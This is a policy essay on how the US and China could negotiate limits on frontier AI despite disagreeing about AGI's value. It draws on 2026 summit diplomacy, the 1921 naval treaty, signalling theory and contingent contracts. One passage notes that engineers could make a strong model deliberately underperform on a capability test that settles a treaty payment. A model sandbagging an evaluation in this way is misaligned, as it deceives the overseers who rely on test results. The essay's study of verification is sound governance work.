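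If Trump does expect a great deal from AGI and also expects to win, differing beliefs may not produce a deal. Suppose A in the worked example were just as convinced about AGI but confident of winning, so that B's restraint was worth only 50 to it instead of 100. Stopping its own work would still cost A 60, so A would need a payment of 10 to sign. B would also need a payment of 10, so no price could satisfy both.

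In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest account of what Washington wanted from the dialogue. He wanted it to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and to keep "human judgment firmly in command". But he warned that "we should harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences, and that their interests would not always coincide.

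China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same event, according to Phoenix's Chinese-language report *Bessent: US to focus on "super intelligence" in talks with China* (2026). Xie said the future was bright and the road winding, and asked both countries to put cooperation first. Phoenix put the Chinese for "super intelligence" in quotation marks, then described the purpose of the talks as controlling the risks of AI. The English-language report in The Straits Times also put the term in quotation marks. Journalists in both languages evidently treat it as the administration's own term, so Chinese specialists are unlikely to misread it seriously, but a busy minister who sees only a translated summary could still get it wrong.

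### Shenzhen in November

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Three days earlier the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

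The two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had talked about superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but had not discussed a definition. They may therefore have meant different things by the word. If Trump meant the whole AI industry and Xi meant machines beyond human control, each would have left believing the other shared his concerns, and neither would have learned how much the other valued AGI.

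On the same day, Trump told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called on the two countries to address AI's security risks together, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These positions allow for a small bilateral agreement but leave little room for a limit on frontier AI.

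The most concrete result came out the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that both presidents wanted humans involved in military uses of AI. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and also that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Only the first version would cover a drone that dodges a missile by itself. The pledge would affect weapons that armies already have if SI means all AI, but nothing that exists if it means superintelligence.

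The pledge goes further than the one Biden and Xi made about nuclear weapons in 2024, and further than McGuire expected. But a week after Bessent's interview, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). No outsider can see whether a person or a program chose a target, so for now the pledge is not a credible commitment. It may still be useful if it leads officers on both sides to write the same rule into their procedures.

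In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He saw no contradiction, and there is little, because two countries can compete over AI while both wanting to avoid a war started by a computer.

It is unclear whether the dialogue due in November met separately from the presidents. Two days before the summit it had not yet met, and no official had said who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Reports from Shenzhen describe what the presidents discussed, and by early December neither government seems to have announced a session of the dialogue. If none took place, that may matter little, since Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami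 in mid-December. But the November date was one of the few promises in the September texts that an outsider could check.

### Who else speaks for America

Much of what Beijing hears about AGI comes from American companies. They usually describe a race in which AGI is close, whoever builds it first will gain a lasting advantage, and China is right behind. Each company then says what it needs from the US government to win.

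American executives have drawn opposite conclusions from the AI race with China, and each conclusion suited the speaker's business. In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House proposals that included relief from state AI laws and the freedom to train on copyrighted material. It warned that if Chinese developers had free access to data and American ones did not, the race was effectively over. Two months earlier Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that strict limits on chip sales could decide whether China would match America when AI surpassed almost all people, which he expected in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories that need those chips. Jensen Huang, who ran the chip seller Nvidia until November 2026, called the export controls a failure and said they had pushed China to build its own chips.

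None of this shows that they were lying. People who expect AGI soon are more likely than others to found a company to build it, and investors are more likely to fund founders who expect it, so the people with a financial reason to promote AGI also tend to believe in it. A Chinese analyst may conclude that Altman or Amodei is sincere, but that settles very little, because a sincere enthusiast can be wrong and the US government may not share his view.

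Transformer's history of how the race story reached Washington, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's point about companies lobbying against regulation, give Beijing good reason to discount what executives say. But a Chinese official could also use them to dismiss every American warning as marketing, including the sincere ones. Critics of the race story have interests too. Graylin, who says that Washington has misdiagnosed the race, has run technology businesses in China, so calmer relations would suit him. Journalists and academics gain readers by exposing the hype that founders use to attract investors.

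Some Americans want to slow AI development. AI developers signed a letter in 2026 on pacing the frontier, and ChinaTechNews reports that prominent people in technology and politics increasingly called for stricter regulation in the weeks before the September summit. A developer that asks for a slower pace seems to be arguing against its own commercial interest, which makes the request more believable than a demand to go faster. The request is still not conclusive evidence of sincerity, because a laboratory that had fallen behind would welcome time to catch up, and one that was ahead might like rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. Signing also requires no sacrifice until somebody enforces the slower pace. A company that delayed its own best model while its rivals went ahead would send a much stronger signal.

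Beijing hears mixed messages from America. The president says America must win, his treasury secretary says it is already winning, and the companies say it will lose without the policy they favour. Some of the people building the technology want everyone to slow down. Beijing cannot average these statements into a single American valuation of AGI, because the speakers want different things and only some of them can bind the government.

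American conduct is a little easier to interpret. Washington lets Nvidia sell the H200 to China, but nothing better. A government that was sure AGI would arrive within two years and decide the rivalry would be unlikely to sell its rival even second-tier chips. One that thought AI was an ordinary industry might not bother to control rented computers abroad. The policy fits a government that thinks AI matters a great deal but has not settled on a particular forecast, or one whose officials disagree. After the Shenzhen trip, Bessent had to play down differences between his views on chips and those of the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

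### Why Chinese analysts distrust American safety proposals

Some Chinese analysts suspect that Washington becomes interested in guardrails when its lead is small. A limit agreed then would stop China just as it was catching up. The suspicion is plausible, since estimates of the American lead range from two to eight months.

The events of 2026 don't fit very well with the Chinese suspicion that Americans warn about superintelligence in order to freeze a shrinking lead. A government with that aim would press for limits, but Trump resisted them in September and spoke against global rules in November, when Xi asked for coordination. Bessent's public answer is that America is in a position to talk because it is ahead. The suspicion better fits some American researchers and former officials, who do want limits. American hawks have the reverse suspicion, that Beijing talks about safety because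 it is behind. Either side can dismiss the other's concern this way, wherever the other stands in the race, so neither explanation helps much in telling real concern from false.

Another suspicion in Beijing is that joint testing of AI models would be a way to collect intelligence. This is partly right, because any test reveals what a model can do. The United States has also already used test results to compete with China. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof of American superiority and warned against relying on foreign AI. A Chinese laboratory that handed over an unreleased model could reasonably expect the American government to publicize its faults.

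Bessent is asking for less than this. He wants the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", which would let each government test its own companies' models without showing them to the other. Sharing methods would still reveal something, which is a concern for both sides. A good test of whether a model could help to make a biological weapon contains questions that no government would want to give a rival. The two sides could start with procedures that carry no dangerous content, such as how long testers should spend trying to break a model's safeguards. Some Chinese scholars already favour narrow exchanges like this and think a sweeping agreement is unrealistic.

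Beijing also has to consider that a later American government may drop the deal. Ng reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge. This did not reassure Beijing, and Trump's party had just lost control of Congress. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see shifting politics in Washington as a threat to the détente, along with the new chip restrictions and the unfinished tariff deal. The AI agreements exist only as announcements that the two governments worded differently, so a new president could abandon them without anyone's approval. The Geneva talks have already restarted once. The Biden administration met the Chinese a single time, and two years later officials began again under a different department.

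Trump has reversed much of what Biden did, yet he extended Biden's agreement on nuclear weapons, the one specific promise from the Biden years, to other military decisions. Americans can cite this in reply, and add that Beijing can leave an agreement just as quietly. Both points are fair, but the promise lasted because neither president had to give up anything to keep it. A frontier limit would cost American companies a great deal of money every year, and they would lobby each new administration to end it.

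If Chinese officials behave like the participants in the experiments on adversaries' offers, Beijing would also discount the proposals somewhat because they came from Washington. Better arguments from Bessent would not change that, but regular meetings might. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts valued the September summit mostly for its working groups, since it produced no major breakthrough. The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, which may be short-lived because the tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

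## The Washington Naval Conference and other ways to learn a rival's real limit

On 12 November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington to stop a race to build battleships. He proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan cancel their building programmes, scrap dozens of ships and keep battleship fleets in the ratio 10:10:6. The Japanese delegation, led by the navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, publicly asked for seven rather than six. Naval officers on both sides thought the difference might decide whether Japan could hold off the American fleet in a war.

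On 28 November Tokyo told Kato how far he could retreat. If he could not get 10:7, he was to try for 10:6.5, and failing that he could accept 10:6, as long as Japan kept its new battleship *Mutsu* and the powers froze or reduced their defences in the Pacific. A secret American bureau in New York, run by the codebreaker Herbert Yardley, had read the message by 2 December, according to *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, an article from the US National Security Agency. Hughes kept pressing for 10:6, and Tokyo gave up 10:7 about a week later. Yardley afterwards compared the American position to playing stud poker after seeing the opponent's hole card.

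### What the intercept was worth

Ferris (2015), in *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932*, accepts that Yardley's intercepts helped the Americans force Japan down to 10:6, but thinks Hughes might have got that ratio without them. Britain and the United States both demanded it and had strong bargaining positions, and the New York Times had guessed how far Japan would retreat.

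The diplomatic record supports him. Hughes had already called 10:6 "essential" in a telegram to Tokyo more than a week before the Japanese instructions went out (State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*). The same telegram quotes a statement by Kato that Japan wanted "slightly greater than 60 percent", which was hardly a firm demand for 70. On 1 December, the day before Yardley's bureau finished decoding the message, Kato told the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, that an understanding about Pacific bases would make 10:6 easier to explain at home, and let him pass this on to Hughes. Soon afterwards the American ambassador in Tokyo reported that members of Japan's Privy Council "understood that 70% would not be insisted upon" (Warren, *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State*).

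So the intercept mostly gave Hughes confidence. He could refuse 10:6.5 knowing that Kato had permission to go lower. Without it, he might have worried that one more refusal would wreck the conference.

Japan got a lot in return. The U.S. Naval Institute explains that Japanese strategists doubted they could win a war in the Pacific at 10:6, so Kato asked for limits on bases to make up for it. The three powers agreed not to strengthen their bases and fortifications in listed Pacific territories, including the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong, Formosa and several Japanese island chains, but not Hawaii or Singapore. With no strong American bases nearby, Japan's smaller fleet could do more against an American fleet that had to cross the ocean. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*. Ferris judges that Japan did better in naval terms than either Britain or the United States, since it scrapped far fewer ships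 and would have fallen far behind if the building race had gone on.

Japan seems to have wanted both a higher naval ratio and a freeze on bases. Tokyo's private instructions told Kato to accept the freeze together with a 10:6 ratio only after he had tried for a higher one. One naval critic therefore oversimplified when he called the argument over the ratio "a cloud of dust thrown in the air to conceal the real objective" in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922).

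Hughes also kept a secret. Before the conference, leading senators had told the American delegation that Congress would never pay for large Pacific bases, so he gave up bases the United States was unlikely to build. If Tokyo had known this, it could have asked for more. His position resembled that of a government that doubts AGI will arrive and trades its restraint for concessions from a government that expects it.

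The R Street Institute, which opposes any binding AI agreement with China, cites the naval treaty as a warning. Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934 and then built the ships it wanted. R Street argues that the other signatories had by then planned their navies around limits that Japan no longer accepted. But the United States caused some of its own weakness. Ferris points out that in the 1920s it did not build all the ships the treaty allowed because it was unwilling to spend the money, and the actual ratio of British, American and Japanese strength slipped to almost 5-4-3.

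### What changes when one side knows the limit

The worked example shows the value of knowing a rival's real limit. B's restraint is worth up to 40 to A. Suppose A thinks the minimum B would accept is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60, and A can make one final offer. A's best offer is 20, which B accepts a third of the time, so A gains 6.7 on average and B gains 3.3.

If A could read B's instructions, it would offer just enough whenever B's minimum was below 40. They would then reach a deal two-thirds of the time, and A's average gain would double to 13.3. The two sides together would gain more, because no worthwhile deal would fail, but B would gain almost nothing, which is less than if it had kept its minimum secret.

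Knowing a rival's limit does not help if no deal is acceptable to both sides. When the naval powers met again in Geneva in 1927, British codebreakers were reading the main American and Japanese codes. The talks collapsed anyway, according to Ferris, because Britain wanted a larger cruiser fleet than any American government would pay to match.

Negotiators can also find it hard to use what they know about a rival's weakness. At the London naval conference of 1930, British codebreakers learned how much Tokyo feared the cost of replacing its battleships. British and American diplomats only hinted at this, partly because their own central banks wanted Japan's finances to recover. When the diplomats pressed Tokyo more openly over the ratio, Japanese naval delegates became more hostile.

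The London intercepts showed that Japan's foreign minister, Shidehara Kijuro, was telling the truth about his delays. He gave the British and American ambassadors the same explanation he gave his own delegation. An honest government can therefore gain when a rival reads its messages. A government that sincerely doubts AGI might be glad if American spies found its doubts written down in private. But if it suspected that spies were reading its messages, it could write some for them to find.

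### Judging by conduct

Hughes avoided having to judge Japan's security claims by basing the ratio on what each country had already built, including ships under construction. He told his ambassador that any ratio based on "general assumptions of national needs" would bring back competitive building. His experts put the existing American and Japanese fleets nearer 10:5 than 10:6. A limit on frontier AI could similarly cap each country's computing in proportion to what it already had, so neither government would have to say what AGI was worth to it. But the rule would favour the leader, so Beijing would probably insist on discussing needs. Counting ships also caused a dispute, because Japan said the *Mutsu* was finished and American experts said it was not. Governments could argue in the same way over a data centre with half its chips installed.

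Existing strength reflects means as well as wishes, so an observer of AI has to compare what a government does with what it could have done:

- **Computing.** Suppose one country has 1,000 units of computing power and uses 200 to train frontier models, while another has 50 and uses 40. The first trains far larger models, but the second gives up much more of what it has. Even that comparison can mislead, since a small country must use most of its chips to train any competitive model at all.
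- **Power.** A government that expects AGI in two years has no reason to wait ten for a nuclear plant. If it diverts electricity from factories to data centres now, it probably expects results soon. A country with spare electricity never has to make that choice.
- **Spending.** Public money that a government moves from something it cares about, such as its navy, is better evidence than the sums that companies invest.
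- **Secrecy.** In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that somebody was working on a bomb. A sudden silence from a country's best AI researchers could mean something similar. It could also mean that their employers had decided to protect trade secrets.

A government's conduct is most informative when its options change, as when Washington relaxed its controls on the H200 chip and Beijing restricted imports. Such evidence becomes less reliable once a government knows which measures its rival is watching, because it can leave a showcase data centre idle and train elsewhere.

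### Paying to be believed

A government can also choose an act because a rival will see it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways to make such an act convincing. A leader can sink costs, by spending money that will not come back whatever happens, such as on mobilising troops, or tie hands, by making a public commitment that will be embarrassing to abandon. In Fearon's model, leaders who send either kind of signal never bluff. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this brings a higher risk of war.

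In the AGI case, B could sink costs by closing its training centres for a year before any treaty required it. Suppose B is either a sceptic, which values a year of its AI work at 20, or a believer, which values it at 35. If being taken for a sceptic brought B benefits worth 25, such as lighter export controls, a sceptic would gain 5 by closing the centres and a believer would lose 10. Only a sceptic would close them, so A could believe the signal. But a believer that could move half of its work to a hidden site would give up work worth only 17.5, so it would close the centres too.

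It is harder to signal that AGI is worth a lot. The obvious way is to spend heavily on it, but that produces the chips and data centres that the treaty is supposed to limit. Slantchev argues that military moves both sink costs and tie hands, and that scholars who looked only at the cost were too quick to dismiss mobilisation as a signal. A large data centre also does both, because the money is spent and the government now has chips it can use, so it has more to lose by stopping than it did before it built them. B can end up needing the larger concessions that it at first only claimed to need.

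Reiter (2025) recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that hand-tying has been popular with strategists since the 1950s, when the economist Thomas Schelling proposed it as a way for Washington to make its threats credible. In 1921 Tokyo tried a version of it by steering Japanese newspapers towards a 10:7 ratio, so that its delegates could point to public opinion. Yardley's bureau decoded the telegram that described this, so Hughes had reason to discount the pressure. But the telegram also contained a warning that Tokyo could not control the press for much longer, which suggests that a government may become bound by public opinion it stirred up as a bargaining tactic.

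Public commitments work only if the public would notice a breach. A president can easily commit to rejecting any limit, because voters would see the president accept one. It is much harder to commit credibly to keeping an agreement, because voters would not see a secret training run that broke it. Joining an institution can help a little. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats institutions as both commitments and costly signals, and a hard-fought ratification would at least show that the president was willing to spend effort on the treaty.

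Some signals are less costly for an honest government than for a dishonest one. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two mechanisms to the two already established: installment costs, which a state keeps incurring over time, and reducible costs, which later events can partly offset. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms made people more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low. For example, a government could rebuild a training centre to run services for hospitals. If it kept to the limit, it would recover some of the expense, while a government that meant to resume training would have to rebuild the centre again.

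### Letting the rival choose

Screening means offering a choice of terms so that the choice shows how the chooser values them. A offers B two packages and sees which one B takes, without asking B anything.

Suppose again that B is either a sceptic, which needs 10 to sign, or a believer, which needs 25. Under strict inspection, a sceptic would lose only 3 because there is little to find, while a believer would lose 20 because inspectors would see its most advanced work. A offers B a choice between chips worth 31 with strict inspection and chips worth 26 with light inspection.

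| | Chips worth 31, strict inspection | Chips worth 26, light inspection |
|---|---|---|
| **Sceptical B gains** | 18 | 16 |
| **Convinced B gains** | −14 | 1 |

The sceptic takes more chips with strict inspection, while the believer takes fewer chips with light inspection. The two types choose different packages as long as the difference in payment is more than 3 and less than 20.

This information is expensive for A. If A knew that B was a sceptic, it could buy strict inspection for 13. It has to pay 31 because a sceptic could take the light package instead. A could offer just the strict package, at a low price, but then it would get no deal with a believer. At a price of 26, the light package is worth offering only if A thinks the chance that B would evade the limit is below 14 per cent.

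The choice is still ambiguous if a sceptic has military secrets to protect, though better technology might help. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove how the chip has been used without showing inspectors everything else. If strict checks exposed less, a sceptic with other secrets would have less reason to refuse them, and A would learn more from a refusal.

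Compensating governments with chips could also stop the packages from separating believers from sceptics. A believer has more use for chips, and if it valued them more than four times as highly as a sceptic does, it would take the strict package to get the extra chips. Tariff relief avoids this problem because its value doesn't depend on what a government expects from AGI.

The packages also have to be final, with terms fixed for several years. Once B has chosen strict inspection, A knows that B would have accepted 13. If the agreement comes up for renewal each year, A will be tempted to cut the payment, and a B that foresees this may choose light inspection in the first year just to look like a believer.

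Menus can reduce suspicion as well as reveal information. Ross, who described the street survey about Gorbachev's disarmament plan, suggested that a negotiator list possible concessions and invite the other side to pick one. The Stanford students had preferred whichever plan the university was holding back, and with a menu no option is held back. Washington could offer Beijing a choice of tariff relief, access to older chips or an end to some investment restrictions. Beijing's choice would show what it valued, and Chinese officials would find it harder to dismiss a concession they had selected.

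### Payments that depend on who is right

When two parties disagree about the future, they can make the terms of their agreement depend on what happens. In a 1999 Harvard Business Review article, Max Bazerman and James Gillespie recommended such contingent contracts to business negotiators. Each side bets on its own forecast instead of arguing about it, and a side that refuses to bet on its stated forecast reveals that the forecast was insincere.

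In an earlier calculation, B's AI work was worth 110 if AGI proved decisive and 10 if it did not. B also gained 10 from A's restraint, so it loses 100 by signing in the first case and nothing in the second. If B gives decisive AGI a 10 per cent chance, it therefore needs 10 in compensation to sign, and if it gives a 25 per cent chance, it needs 25. Suppose instead that A promises to pay 100 if AI reaches an agreed capability by a certain date, and nothing otherwise. This covers B's loss in every case, whatever B expects, so B gains nothing by misstating its forecast.

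Unfortunately, A is the side that believes in AGI. If it puts the chance at 70 per cent, it expects to pay 70, which is more than its limit of 40. The contract makes B's honesty unnecessary, but A would accept it only if it thought the chance of AGI was below 40 per cent.

A would do better with the opposite bet, a payment of 28 only if AI does *not* reach the capability. A expects to pay 8.4. The sceptical B, which is 90 per cent sure that the capability will not arrive, expects to receive 25.2 and needs only 10. By their own estimates, A gains 31.6 and B gains 15.2. Their combined gain is 46.8, compared with 30 at a fixed price, and the extra comes entirely from their disagreement.

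This offer can also expose a bluff. A real believer needs 25 and would value the 28 at only 21, so it would refuse. A sceptic pretending to be a believer would have to either refuse too, giving up a deal worth 15.2 to it, or accept and show that it had been lying.

If AGI arrives, though, B receives nothing just when it is most tempted to leave the agreement. Splitting the payment between the two outcomes would reduce this problem by giving B something to lose if it left. If A paid 40 when AGI arrived and 10 when it did not, A would expect to pay 31 and B, the sceptic, would expect to receive 13, so both could still sign.

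### Could anyone run such a contract?

To settle a bet on AGI, both governments would have to agree on whether a system had the stated capability. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes the testing of AI models as an immature science. Small changes in the wording of a test can greatly change the result, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The paper also reports the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be harmless, because answering questions about biology is different from helping someone build a weapon. Righetti suggests deciding what result would convince policymakers and then designing the test around it. For a payment clause, that might mean a trial in which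 an AI system does the paid work of several hundred office staff for three months, with both governments choosing the jobs.

Even a good test would attract cheating. Under the bet that pays B if the capability fails to arrive, A saves 28 if the judges say it has arrived, and B's engineers have a motive to make a strong model do badly on the test. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that the conditions that best capture the level of risk are usually the hardest to verify, while a fixed date is easy to verify but is a poor measure of risk.

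A frontier limit also affects whether the event that settles the bet occurs. If the limit works, AGI may fail to appear because of the treaty, and A would then pay B as if the sceptics had been right. A can allow for this. If it thinks the limit cuts the chance of AGI arriving from 70 to 30 per cent, it expects to pay 19.6, still well under 40. AGI could still arrive under the limit, because a cap on computing power leaves room for progress through better data and algorithms.

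A bet on AGI may also be hard to enforce. If A owed money because AGI had arrived, and A had it, there might be no way to make A pay. States usually pay such debts to protect their reputation, but reputation would matter least to a state with a lasting advantage. A could deposit the money in a neutral country beforehand, but after AGI arrived it might be strong enough to take the money back. A bet that A must pay if AGI fails to arrive avoids most of this problem, because A would still be an ordinary power that needed other countries to trust it.

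A state that expects AGI to overturn everything, or kill everyone, has little use for money that arrives afterwards. A 2017 bet between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, got round this problem. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky is to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. Yudkowsky therefore has the money while he still expects to be able to spend it. A limit has the same form if B restrains itself now and A pays in 2032 if AGI has not come. A gets the restraint it wants at once, but B has to wait and trust a later American or Chinese government to pay for a forecast that proved wrong.

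### Conditions in current proposals

Recent proposals for AI agreements use conditions mainly to decide when limits should apply. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* looked at treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, as well as the Washington naval treaty, and found none that named criteria for ending the whole agreement. It recommends a limit for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. It also considers a council of experts, but warns that governments might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the council and resent being overruled.

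Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that requires strict audits above a threshold of training computation and lets a network of national AI safety institutes pause a project if it finds the risks unacceptable. A sceptical government should accept this readily, because it doubts that any project will become dangerous enough to pause. The concessions a government demands for signing are therefore some evidence of its forecast. If it calls AGI a fantasy but still demands large concessions, it may be misrepresenting what it expects, or it may only be worried about who runs the institutes.

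The chips that Aarne and Petrie describe could make some conditions self-enforcing. If a chip needed a regularly renewed licence to run, A could pay B in chips that worked only while B kept to the limit. That would help because A cannot take the chips back. But B would have to trust that A had not hidden a way to switch them off for other reasons. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each build part of the protection, so that neither had to trust the other's work, and that inspectors could test a random sample of one chip in a thousand. If someone had tampered with a batch of 1,000 chips, inspectors would have about a 63 per cent chance of detecting it.
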